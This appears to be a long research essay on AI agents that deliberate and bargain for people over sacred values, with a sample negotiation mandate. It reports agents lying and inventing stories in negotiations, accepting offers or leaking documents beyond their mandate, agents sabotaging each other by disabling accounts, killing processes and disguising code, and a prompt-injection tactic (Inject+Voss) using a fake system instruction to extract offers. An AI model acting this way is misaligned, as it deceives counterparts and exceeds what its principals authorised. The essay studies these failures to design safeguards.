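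*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes another successor, a public platform on which an AI agent interviews its user, remembers the answers and then deliberates on the user's behalf. The agents write and rank statements in place of users, who can correct anything later.

Agents that relied on memory alone gave more uniform opinions than agents that had interviewed their users on the topic. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between opinions was 0.745 from memory and 0.649 after an interview. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same phrase. A user's refusal is the kind of personal detail that could disappear when agents fall back on a model's usual answer.

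The ranking method adds its own risk. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until that agent reviews it. A statement that proposes building on the cemetery would start halfway up the ranking of someone who would never accept it. A platform for serious conflicts should place such a statement last or ask the user before ranking it.

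Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a single statement, using language models as judges. No method was best both at representing all the agents and at giving a policymaker something to act on. Vague statements cause the same difficulty in max-min ranking, and here it appeared on a platform that was not dealing with an armed conflict.

Some people will not want AI involved at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that certain groups may be much less willing to accept AI mediation. If those groups include the people who most firmly refuse to compromise, they will stay away and the results will show more agreement than there is. An organiser can offer them a human facilitator and put their statements to the same vote as everyone else's.

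### When to leave a sacred issue out

A deliberation can sensibly leave out a sacred issue when people can carry out the rest of what they agree without settling it, just as enemies can keep a truce without recognising each other. A ceasefire and the release of hostages save lives whoever ends up governing Jerusalem, and waiting for an agreement on Jerusalem would have led to more deaths. Repairing the river road doesn't depend on settling the sacred issue either. In such cases, the participants should know that the issue has been left out and have agreed to leave it for later.

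Putting self-determination for both Israelis and Palestinians into practice requires deciding where the borders run and who governs Jerusalem, so broad agreement on the principle postpones the dispute. That agreement can still be worth having if it brings people to the next meeting, but it would be misleading for an organiser to tell a government that the two sides have agreed on a solution.

Delay can also favour one side. If settlements keep expanding or the developer keeps digging while the participants discuss other things, there may be little left to discuss when they return to the sacred issue. An organiser who sets such an issue aside should therefore ask for a pause in whatever is changing it. If the stronger side refuses, the organiser has good reason to put the issue back on the agenda.

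It also matters how the issue was left out. Participants can explain to their communities why they chose to set Jerusalem aside, but if a cut-off score or a filter on the questions removed it, they may not know it is gone. The organiser can prevent this by showing each group, before the final vote, which of its most strongly supported statements the ranking dropped.

One way to use that list is to let each group name a single issue that the final document must mention, however low its score. The limit is needed because Tessler and colleagues warn that participants may misstate their views to sway the result, and a group with unlimited nominations could call everything sacred. The language model can draft a short account of what each side refuses, and people from each side can correct it. Participants would then vote on whether the account is fair. If they voted on the refusal itself, the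 descendants would learn what percentage of their neighbours think their grandparents' graves should stay, a question the descendants never agreed to put to a vote.

The organiser should also agree with each group beforehand who may read the account. Participants need it to understand what remains unresolved, but publishing it during a war could expose them to people on their own side who oppose any dialogue. The whole procedure is an inference from the 2024 dialogues and their weaknesses, and no one appears to have tried it.

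## Instructing an agent that bargains for one party

An AI agent that bargains for one party can commit that party to terms before any person has read them, so the party has to decide beforehand what the agent may offer, reveal and sign. The instructions should account for the strengths and weaknesses of current agents, which researchers have studied mostly in commercial bargaining.

### What bargaining agents do now

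The largest experiment comes from MIT. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025; published in PNAS in 2026), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI negotiators. The agents then bargained with one another 180,098 times over the price of a chair or table, a rental contract or a job contract. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness).

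Agents with warmer prompts earned more for themselves, created more joint value and got better ratings from the agents they faced. One participant told an agent to use ruthless tactics because only winning mattered. It struggled to win much because other agents routinely walked away from it (MIT Sloan, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, 2026).

Warm agents did better because they closed more deals. When a negotiation ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones. Closing the deal is usually the right aim when negotiating over a chair, but a community whose graves are at stake may need an agent that is willing to leave without a deal. The participants also chose how warm to make their prompts, so those who wrote warm ones may have been better at writing prompts.

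Other studies also find that agents settle readily. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargaining over supplies reached agreement 98.9% of the time, although a deal was always worth making there. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two models from 2024 in a game of trading coloured chips. The models made more conciliatory offers than people did, and other copies of the same model usually accepted them.

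Some agents in the MIT competition used methods that human negotiators could not. NegoMate, the overall winner, worked through its role, priorities and walk-away point before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. Another agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, placing instructions for an AI system inside an ordinary message. It sent the other agent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening to final, and promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". It claimed a lot of value this way, but ranked in the bottom 12% for the other agents' satisfaction.

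Agents can also bargain about as well as trained people. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed, against business students finishing a negotiation course. When they bargained only over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the value the deal created. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students, who had just received extra coaching for it, took 53.8%, which was not significantly more than half.

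PieArena gives a deal-breaker a value of minus infinity and adds up points for everything else. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that people's real preferences may not add up this way, and mention taboo trade-offs such as money against safety. The scoring also leaves out the anger an offer can cause when the other side rejects it.

Knowing what the other side wants does not reliably help an agent. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, 100 times in each condition. When the seller's agent received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, it identified them well in its reasoning, yet the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale from 0 (the walk-away point) to 1 (the ideal deal). The seller's loss is less than two standard errors and could be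 chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller.

When Cosentino and colleagues had agents negotiate car sales, sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting anything back. Requiring both agents to name a concession and a matching demand before each offer did not make the deals more efficient. In a dispute over a sacred site, an agent could likewise make a bad offer even with an accurate list of the other side's values. A community's agent might also concede land because it recognised how much the developer wanted it. These risks are inferred from car sales, but they are reasons to enforce a refusal in code as well as in the prompt.

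An agent may also never learn what its principal cares about. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees of the AI company talked to Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read, and then their agents traded books. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, one agent bought a snowboard identical to the one its principal already had. A short interview could just as easily fail to reveal that a grave is sacred to the principal.

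The study closest to the topic of sacred values is Chen's (2025) master's thesis, *Preserving Human Autonomy in AI-Mediated Negotiations*. Chen took prompts from simulated two-party negotiations, counted the outcomes, and assessed qualities such as transparency and consent using Kantian ethics. The agents excelled at trading ordinary interests, but when beliefs and values were involved, they struggled to avoid oversimplifying the moral reasoning or obscuring the cultural context. Chen recommends human checks and technical safeguards for important values.

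These findings fit the other evidence, but the finding about values depends more on the researcher's judgement than a count of deals does. Nobody in a simulation risks losing something sacred, so the thesis cannot show how people with sacred values would respond to such an agent.

### A sample mandate

Some companies are considering written mandates. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), relaying a *Financial Times* report, says that Anthropic has explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Suppose a village council wants such a document for talks with a developer that plans to build beside the village's burial site. It might write:

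| Subject | Instructions to the agent |
|---|---|
| Rent for the east field | Accept $50,000 a year or more. Ask us about offers from $40,000 up to $50,000. Refuse anything lower. |
| Other tradable issues | You may trade working hours, water use and the route of the access road, provided the road stays outside the area marked on our map. |
| The burial site | Do not offer, price or discuss digging, building or any transfer of rights inside the marked area. If the other side raises it, send our approved reply and return to other subjects. |
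| The other side's refusals | If the other side says that something is not for sale, make no offer for it and tell us. |
| Referral | Stop and ask us about any term that mentions the site, any threat, and anything this mandate does not cover. A person signs the final agreement. |
| Disclosure | You may say which acts we exclude. Do not reveal our rent limits, our deadlines or who on the council wants a deal. |
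| Symbolic words | Be polite, but do not write, request or accept an apology or recognition. Send any that arrives to the council chair and the families' representative, who must both approve a reply. |
| Honesty | Do not call anything sacred unless we have said that it is. |
| No deal | You may leave without an agreement. Do not make a concession just to avoid leaving. |

The two rent limits follow a design in *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026). The paper tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 1,435 simulated negotiations each, over matters such as refunds and medical bills. An agent could accept good offers without asking, had to ask before accepting middling ones, and had to refuse the rest. Depending on the model, agents accepted a middling offer without asking, or shared a protected document without permission, in 2% to 23% of negotiations.

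The council would therefore need software that blocks an unauthorised acceptance. Liu tried this on one model, and the block stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements. Adding a checklist of duties to the prompt did not significantly raise the share of negotiations that the agent handled properly. The block did not significantly raise it either, because it did not check messages and the agent kept revealing secrets. Liu did not test the strongest commercial models, which may follow a mandate better.

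Listing the other tradable issues lets the agent trade concessions freely among them. However, an issue that seems harmless can affect the site. For example, heavy lorries on a permitted road might pass during a funeral, and the agent can't take this into account unless the council has said that it matters.

The ban on discussing the site is strict because an agent that debates the graves may end up debating terms for them. An approved reply such as "The site is not part of these talks" avoids starting that debate. The drawback is that the agent cannot explore whether the families would agree to move graves that the river threatens, though people from the council can raise this themselves. The map is important too, because a ban on selling "the cemetery" might not cover a clause that leases out "the northern parcel" for 99 years.

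The clause on the other side's refusals keeps the agent from making a taboo offer. The developer's agent needs it even more, because the developer is the one likely to offer money for graves. But the clause also lets a dishonest party veto any subject by calling it sacred.

Many people would like to approve terms themselves. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) summarises an experiment in which more than 200 people preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, even though they got better outcomes when an AI delegate negotiated for them. The council might reasonably let the delegate negotiate the rent alone, but when the terms concern a burial site, a better outcome cannot make up for losing control of the decision.

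However, a council that receives 40 referred questions a day will start approving them without reading them. Pausing to consult the council can also reveal a limit. If the agent pauses only when the rent offer passes $40,000, the developer can work out where the council's interest begins. The agent could avoid this by pausing after every round, whatever the offer.

The council may also change its mind during the talks. When Liu's simulated principals raised their minimum partway through, 13% of the agreements that followed met the old minimum but not the new one. The council should therefore update the blocking software directly, not just send the agent a message.

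Under the disclosure clause, as in a mediation, the agent names the excluded acts but keeps the reasons private. The safest way to protect the families' reasons and exceptions is to leave them out of the agent's instructions, so that an attack like Inject+Voss cannot extract them.

The clause on symbolic words allows the agent to be friendly. In the MIT competition, gratitude, positive language and questions were all associated with reaching deals. "Thank you for the revised map" is ordinary courtesy, but "We accept your regret over what your surveyors did" would forgive something on the families' behalf. Requiring two approvers makes it less likely that one official will forgive too readily. But the approvers can disagree for weeks, and the developer may take the silence as contempt, so the agent should confirm that it has received the developer's words and that people are considering them.

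The honesty clause prevents agents from making up useful stories. In Project Deal, an agent told another that it had been busy moving into a new place, a detail Claude had invented. An agent that invents a house move might also invent a grandmother's grave if that seemed likely to win the argument. The clause is a disadvantage to the council only if it wanted to bluff.

Allowing agents to leave the negotiation counteracts their tendency to settle, but an agent may leave too early and lose a favorable deal on water and rent. The council can reduce that risk by requiring the agent to report why it wants to leave and to wait a day before leaving.

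### Failures and how to notice them

**The agent sells what it should not.** PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* journalists talked an AI shop agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. If an agent gives away part of a burial site, the concession may be harder to spot, such as an option to buy in the appendix of a long contract. The council can find it by comparing the final text and maps with the mandate.

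A good financial result does not prove that the agent stayed within its mandate. Across all the models in Liu's test, agents broke at least one duty of loyalty, authority or confidentiality in 48% of agreements. Of those agreements, 29% still gave the principal more than its minimum.

**The agent insults the other side with money.** If the developer's agent offers $200,000 for the graves, the council's agent may reply politely, without any sign of anger. In the MIT competition, the AI agents' ratings of their own satisfaction correlated at 0.576 with people's ratings in a validation study, which accounts for only about a third of the variation. A transcript could therefore look friendly even if the offer would offend the families.

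Repeated offers are a better warning sign than tone. Software can flag a second offer for anything the other side has already refused to trade and stop the agent from raising the price.

**The agent reveals a red line, and the other side exploits it.** In one of Liu's negotiations, an internet company offered a customer a credit of $140. The customer's agent asked for $165, but threatened to complain if the credit was less than $145. The company then settled at $145. Agents revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

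Liu programmed the other side to exploit any limit it learned, which AI negotiators often fail to do. Scores ran from 0 (a deal at the limit) to 1 (the best deal an honest agent could get), and revealing the limit lowered two language models' scores by about 0.3. A final price exactly at the limit is therefore a reason to read the transcript to see whether the agent revealed it.

Revealing a sacred value can hurt the party that holds it, because it shows the other side what to threaten. Suppose the developer never planned to dig near the wall. After learning how much the graves matter to the council, it announces a test trench beside them and offers to cancel the trench if the council accepts $15,000 less in rent. The council would be giving up rent for protection the graves already had. The sign of this tactic is a new threat to the site that comes with a demand about something else. Under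 the mandate, the agent refers such threats to people, because refusing the demand puts the graves at risk and accepting it encourages another threat.

### False claims that something is sacred

A party can also claim a sacred value that it does not hold. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why this might work in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede, as long as the other side knows. If a seller believes that a buyer cannot pay more than $20,000, the seller has to accept $20,000 or lose the sale. A party that claims a sacred value likewise signals that no offer will change its answer, and decent people hesitate to test the claim.

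Suppose the developer's agent says that the village's access road cannot cross an orchard because the orchard is a memorial to the founder's family, but the developer actually intends to sell the orchard later. Keeping the road out is worth 30 points to the developer, but if the council disbelieves the story and leaves, the developer loses a deal worth 60. If q is the chance that the council believes the story, the developer gains on average from lying when 30q > 60(1 − q), which means q must exceed two thirds. A developer that expects to deal with the village again has more to lose, so it needs a higher q.

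AI agents do lie in negotiations. In PieArena, the lie rate was 11.3% for Grok 4, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23.3% when the negotiation covered several issues and 50.4% when it covered only price. Zhu and colleagues suggest that bargaining only over price leaves more room for stories that nobody can check, and claims that something is sacred often can't be checked either.

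Agents that lied more than their opponents took a larger share, by 3.23 percentage points for each unit of difference in the lie rate. If the rates run from 0 to 1, one unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, so the advantage was small. This finding is also only a correlation, and the models that lied more may have differed in other ways.

Liu tested a related bluff, in which the other side invented a legal or policy cap on what it could pay. Agents handled the negotiation properly, and broke a duty, about as often as they did against a cooperative opponent. This does not show that agents see through false constraints, because an agent could believe the invented cap, accept less than it might have got and still pass the test if the deal was above its principal's minimum.

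Raising the price could expose a bluff, but it would insult a sincere party. Other evidence does less harm:

| Evidence that a claim is sincere | Why a bluffer would struggle to produce it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremonies or refused offers from before the talks | An invented value has no history | Some communities keep no written records, and real values can be new |
| A permanent restriction that also binds the claimant | The bluffer would lose the chance to sell later | A sincere party may distrust the courts or need to move graves in a flood |
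| The same claim made to the party's own members | Members may object to a false account of their values | Leaders can mislead their members too |
| Requests for protection or recognition instead of a larger payment | A bluffer usually wants something material | A sincere party may also want compensation for past harm |

The restriction is the most informative, because what a party gives up by accepting it depends on whether the party's claim is true. A family that really regards the orchard as a memorial loses nothing it wanted by promising never to build on it or sell it. If a lying developer could later sell the orchard for 50 points, it would give up more by making the promise than the 30 points it gains from the lie. But if a sale would bring only 20 points, the developer could lie, accept the restriction and still come out 10 points ahead.

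An agent needs to take more care when it uses old records to judge whether a claim to a sacred value is sincere. Suppose half of such claims are sincere, and old records exist for 80% of the sincere claims and 10% of the false ones. A claim with records then has an 89% chance of being sincere (0.40 / 0.45), and one without records has an 18% chance (0.10 / 0.55). But if a community passes on its history by word of mouth, and records exist for only 30% of its sincere claims, a claim without records has a 44% chance of being sincere (0.35 / 0.80). An agent that used the first set of numbers for this community would treat many sincere claims as false.

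A claim that first appears when the land becomes valuable may still be sincere, because values can emerge under threat, so its timing is only limited evidence against it. The parties could exchange lists of excluded acts before anyone makes an offer, so that neither can tailor its claims to what the other wants. They should be able to add to the lists later if they explain what has changed.

When the evidence is unclear, the agent should make no offer for the item and give nothing in return for the claim itself. In the orchard case, the village would reroute its road but would not accept less rent out of respect for the memorial. A false claim then gains the developer only the orchard. If a claim requires the other side to give up something important, such as its only route to the river, the agent should hand the matter to people.

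Widespread bluffing would hurt sincere parties most. If companies' agents routinely described profitable land as sacred, other agents would learn to answer every such claim with a higher offer. A community with a real burial site would then receive the offers that its refusal should have prevented.

### Who gets blamed for an offensive offer

Legal responsibility is the clearer part of the question. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that case concerned information given to a customer, and Anthropic writes that there are no policy and legal frameworks yet for AI models that make deals on people's behalf.

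The public may not blame whoever is legally responsible. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let one player choose between a fair and an unfair division of money, or leave the choice to a second player. When the second player chose the unfair division, the people who lost out mostly punished that player rather than the one who had delegated. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung similarly found that when conversations with AI-suggested replies went badly, people assigned the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have given to the other person.

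This pattern also fits an earlier experiment, in which an AI label made the sender of an accusation seem less cold. A developer might therefore escape some of the anger if its agent offered money for graves. But none of these experiments involved a sacred value, and people may be less forgiving when one is involved. Whoever wrote the message, a taboo offer suggests that the developer was willing to treat the graves as goods. People may also blame the developer for letting its agent keep making such offers.

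The mandate can help settle who is at fault. If it banned offers for the site and the agent made one anyway, the developer can show the families the clause and explain the changes it has made since. If the mandate said only to get the land at the best price, blaming the software would be dishonest. Either way, a person should withdraw the offer quickly in the developer's own name, since a second automated message would probably make things worse.

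If people do blame the agent, a cynical principal could let it make an insulting offer and disown the offer only if the other side objects. The parties can discourage this by agreeing before the talks that every offer from an agent counts as its principal's own. The developer would then have to answer for the first offer its agent made for the graves, so it would have a reason to write the ban into the agent's mandate.

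## Getting agents to cooperate when their principals' values differ

Two agents can follow their mandates faithfully and still miss a deal that would benefit both principals, because they have different ideas of what is fair. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call it normative disagreement when parties disagree about which principle to use in choosing among agreements that would benefit everyone. They had in mind cases such as two companies that train their agents separately and send them to negotiate without first agreeing on a standard of fairness.

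### A game with two fair outcomes

Their example is a small game, illustrated here with an invented story. A developer and a village need to agree on a route for a shared road. The northern route is worth 4 points to the developer and 1 to the village. The southern route is worth 2 to each. If they can't agree, nobody builds a road and both get nothing.

| Outcome | Developer, village | Total | Worse-off party | Product |
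|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern route | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Southern route | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin toss between the routes | 3, 1.5 on average | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A rule that maximises total welfare selects the northern route, while one that makes the worse-off party as well off as possible selects the southern route. The Nash rule, which maximises the product of the two parties' expected gains, selects the coin toss.

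All three rules are impartial: they would make the same choice if the parties swapped places. Impartiality rules out some demands. If the options were worth (15, 10) and (1, 11) to the two parties, no impartial rule would choose (1, 11), which has a lower total, more inequality and less for the worst-off party. Impartiality also settles symmetric disputes, such as a choice between (3, 2) and (2, 3), where every impartial rule allows a coin toss that gives each party 2.5 on average. But it doesn't settle the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2).

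Total welfare and the worst-off rule also depend on the scale each principal uses for its points. Suppose the village multiplies all its scores by ten without changing its preferences. The northern route is now worth (4, 10) and the southern route (2, 20). Total welfare switches to the southern route, and the worst-off rule switches to the northern one. The Nash rule still picks the coin toss, which is an advantage when each side's agent assigns its own points.

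### When agents trained on different rules meet

Stastny and colleagues tested the problem with simple reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. Some followed a plan that was best under a given rule and punished partners who departed from it. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents cooperated well. In games like the road dispute, they did slightly worse when they shared a rule and much worse when they didn't.

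The clearest numbers come from a game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. The agents can pick up some coins only together, and these shared coins benefit one agent more than the other. A rule that maximises total welfare has them always collect the shared coins, while a rule that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin alone. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible under at least one of the two rules, and 0 means cooperation failed.

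One pairing of a total-welfare agent with an inequality-averse agent scored 0.12. Agents in this game sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. When the two agents swapped rules, they scored 0.92, probably because neither then did anything the other counted as cheating. Different principles therefore do not always cause failure, and testing only one arrangement could miss the problem.

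The researchers then built agents that could switch rules. Each agent first checks whether its partner is following another rule on a list of acceptable ones. If so, it draws a new rule from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits no acceptable rule. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, letting the inequality-averse agent switch raised the score to 0.69, and letting the total-welfare agent switch raised it to 0.91.

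An agent that accepts either rule is at a disadvantage against a partner that accepts only the rule it prefers, because they end up following the partner's rule. In the road dispute, a developer's agent that insists on the northern route gets 4 from a flexible opponent. If both agents are flexible and settle on each route half the time, it gets 3 on average. Against an opponent that insists on the southern route, it gets 2 by being flexible and nothing by insisting. If p is the chance that the village's agent insists, the developer does better by insisting when 4(1 − p) > 3(1 − p) + 2p, or p < 1/3. The threshold is the same for the village. Each side therefore has a reason to insist if it expects the other to give way, but if both expect this and insist, no road is built.

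Stastny and colleagues argue that better engineering can't remove this trade-off entirely. They present the work as a first illustration. The games had two players who knew each other's payoffs, but real negotiators rarely know the other side's. The designers also wrote the list of acceptable rules, and a community might reject every rule on it.

### Language-model agents with different principles

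The closest successor that uses language models is *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), which simulates a hospital. Two agents debated for three rounds over how to divide beds, drugs and nursing hours among eight patients. One agent received texts on an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or John Rawls's priority for the worst off. The other received either no theory or instructions to discriminate by age, race or class.

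The agents did not reliably follow their theories. Agents with utilitarian texts averaged 5.17 on expected survival, the utilitarian measure, which was lower than the 5.54 averaged by agents with texts on prioritising the disadvantaged. A principal who tells an agent to maximise total welfare may therefore get something else. Both models in the experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

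Debate didn't get the agents to agree either. When a Rawlsian agent debated a discriminating one, the Rawlsian agent's final plan met 59% of the needs of the patient it served worst, while the discriminating agent's plan met 6%. Chaki and colleagues argue that contesting a biased proposal makes the joint outcome fairer, but two plans this far apart are hardly an agreement. The experiment also didn't pair two agents with different ethical theories, which would directly test normative disagreement.

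Principals may also give instructions that no rule can reconcile. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs, disabling accounts, killing competing processes and disguising their own code.

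Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to step in. Agents should do the same when their principals' sacred values conflict. But each truce was between copies of one model, and Anthropic notes that copies tend to act alike. Agents from rival companies might not recognise each other's good faith as easily.

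An agreement between language-model agents is weak evidence that they have resolved a difference in principle, because one agent may only have given in. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested agents on 160 trading tasks and found that they reached deals easily but struggled to find ones that were both efficient and evenly split. In a chip-trading game run by Qian and colleagues, people and models achieved similar total gains, but people made concessions out of a sense of fairness, while the models settled readily. Training may partly explain why agents give in, since *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that developers mostly train agents to help the person they are talking to, and seldom to defend an absent principal against that person.

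### Adding a sacred value to the game

Stastny and colleagues did not include sacred values in their game. The extension below is the author's analysis, not an experimental result.

Suppose the northern route crosses the village's sacred burial ground. The payoffs still count only material benefits, so the village's 1 point stands for a quicker trip to market. Maximizing total welfare would mean taking the northern route, while the worst-off rule would favor the southern route, but only because the village would gain more materially there.

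A side payment removes that protection. If the developer takes the northern route and pays the village 1.5 points, each side ends up with 2.5. The total is 5, the worse-off party has 2.5 and the product is 6.25, so the northern route now ranks above the southern one under all three rules. The payment has ended the normative disagreement, which would be an excellent result in an ordinary dispute, but here the agents have agreed to a taboo trade-off of money for a road through the graves.

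If the software deletes the northern route before applying any rule, only the southern route and no deal remain. All three rules then lead to the southern route, as would a lexical order that put the graves first. Respecting the refusal also ends the disagreement without offending anyone. But it shifts gains to the village, which gets 2 instead of the 1.5 it would expect from a coin toss. A village with no burial ground could gain by inventing one, so the developer's agent has reason to look for evidence that the claim is sincere.

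The coin toss is the hardest rule to defend here. Its average of 1.5 points counts a 50% chance of losing the graves as half a loss. But villagers who agree to the toss agree to give up the graves if they lose, so they would be taking part in the act their rule forbids. People with absolute values do accept some risk, but Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment suggests that few would accept even a one in ten chance of a forbidden harm, let alone a 50% chance. Taking turns gives the same average over many rounds, and it can work for two congregations sharing a hall on Sundays, but it can't work for the cemetery because building over it is irreversible.

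A coin toss is easier to justify when both options violate a sacred value. Suppose the southern route would destroy the other party's shrine. Often the right answer is to reject both routes and build no road. But if the valley needs a road to escape floods, one party has to lose something sacred, and a coin toss at least avoids ruling that one party's dead matter less than the other's god.

A lottery might look careless, since people in Tetlock's hospital experiment resented a quick tragic choice, and few decisions are quicker than a coin toss. But the Coptic Orthodox Church chooses its pope by having a blindfolded child draw one of three names, because its members believe that God guides the draw. Whether a lottery offends a community depends on what its members believe about chance, so an agent should not propose one over a sacred value until people on both sides have said they would accept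 it.

### Four remedies and their best objections

**Exchanging concessions within the sacred domain.** Each side makes a symbolic concession, and neither pays the other. This remedy has the most direct evidence from people, in the West Bank and Gaza experiments. Agents could look for pairs of concessions and let their principals decide. The best objection is that often only one side has anything sacred at stake. A developer can apologise for sending machines into a cemetery, but if its interest in the land is purely commercial, it has nothing comparable to give up.

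**Each principal can decide within a separate domain.** The village decides what happens inside the cemetery wall and the developer decides what happens on its own land, so they don't need to agree on what is fair. Agents can divide their work in the same way. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, the older models changed the same files and abandoned much of the conflicting work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed far more of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files.

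The best objection to giving each party a separate domain is that people care about what happens in one another's domains. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that letting each person decide within his own domain can then leave everyone worse off. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would like to read it, but would enjoy making the prude read it even more. If each decides only what he reads, the libertine reads the book, although both would prefer the prude to read it. Sacred values often concern what other people do in their own domains, and separation fails altogether if two faiths claim the same hill.

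Before discussing routes, the agents could agree on a procedure, such as deleting every excluded act, applying the Nash rule to what remains and referring any deadlock to people. Stastny and colleagues use the term "higher-order norm" for a norm that guides the choice among other norms, and suggest training agents to deliberate about which principles to use.

The best objection is that negotiating over the rule reopens the dispute over the road. In the road game, the developer gets 4 under total welfare, 3 under the Nash rule and 2 under the worst-off rule, while the village gets 1, 1.5 and 2, so they rank the three rules in opposite orders. A procedure is easier to agree on before either side knows which routes are available. That makes it more useful for parties who expect to deal with each other for years than for two that meet over a single site.

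Edelman and colleagues propose that language-model agents tell one another which values they will act on. A promise to take the southern route covers one decision, but a commitment such as "we do not disturb the dead, ours or yours" also lets the other side predict how the agent will act if a flood exposes a grave or a surveyor finds an unmarked one. Both agents can then search more widely for plans that serve the stated values. Edelman and colleagues also propose that agents ask whether each party could justify an agreement to the other, as well as whether each would gain.

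The best objection is that any agent can claim a principle it won't follow. Edelman and colleagues list this among their open questions and concede that their general approach is still mostly theoretical. An agent may also misstate its principal's values unintentionally.

The way a system collects values can cause a different problem. Edelman and colleagues describe a study that asked people how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some first gave answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but after reflection they focused on whether she could consult trusted mentors and connect the choice to her own faith. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair even if their own value did not win. That is encouraging for writing a chatbot's guidelines, but in a negotiation, a system that turns "never" into "consult someone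 wise" may hide a refusal that the other side needs to know about.

When two agents bargain over land near a burial ground, the safest first steps are to give each principal a separate domain to control and to remove unacceptable options from the negotiation, because neither step requires the principals to agree about fairness. The agents can settle the remaining issues through an agreed procedure. Explaining a principal's values helps the other side understand a refusal, but it shouldn't replace a constraint that software can enforce.

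### Training agents to reach agreement

Developers can also try to train models directly to resolve value conflicts. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) paired a 14-billion-parameter model with a frozen copy of itself and gave the two opposed personas. They discussed 1,100 invented dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator. They had up to seven turns to agree on a plan, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed. The copy being trained then summarized the solution.

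GPT-4o-mini also scored each summary from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", meaning how far it expanded people's knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Dialogues that ended without agreement scored zero. During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's conflict resolution to the original model's in 57% to 63% of comparisons with a clear winner, depending on how the models generated text.

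This shows that the training made agreement more frequent and more convincing to another language model, but not that the agreements respected what the personas stood for. Most of the 25 pairs differ in working style. For example, one persona wants the cheapest option and its opponent wants premium resources, or one wants a formal memo and the other a friendly chat. A good compromise on such preferences is weak evidence of how the model would handle a sacred value, such as a refusal to sell graves.

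The scoring also works against refusals. For each dilemma, the method generates eight dialogues, subtracts the group's average score from each dialogue's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven dialogues end in agreement and score 4, while the eighth scores zero because a persona refuses to give up something sacred. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.3, so each agreement gets a training signal of about +0.4 and the refusal gets about −2.6. The model learns to avoid whatever led to the refusal, even if ending without a deal was the right outcome.

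The procedure's one safeguard is that the judge is instructed not to count an agent's unwilling concession as agreement, but a persona that gives in politely will pass. Each agent saw only the two most recent turns of the dialogue, so it could lose track of its opponent's earlier objections. Nobody asked the frozen copy whether the final summary was acceptable to its persona.

In one of the published examples, a conflict seems resolved but isn't. A therapist learns that a client committed a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model's answer is to guide the client towards confessing voluntarily. A judge praised this as a realistic synthesis, but it satisfies both personas only if the client agrees. If the client refuses, the therapist must still choose between confidentiality and justice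 for the prisoner.

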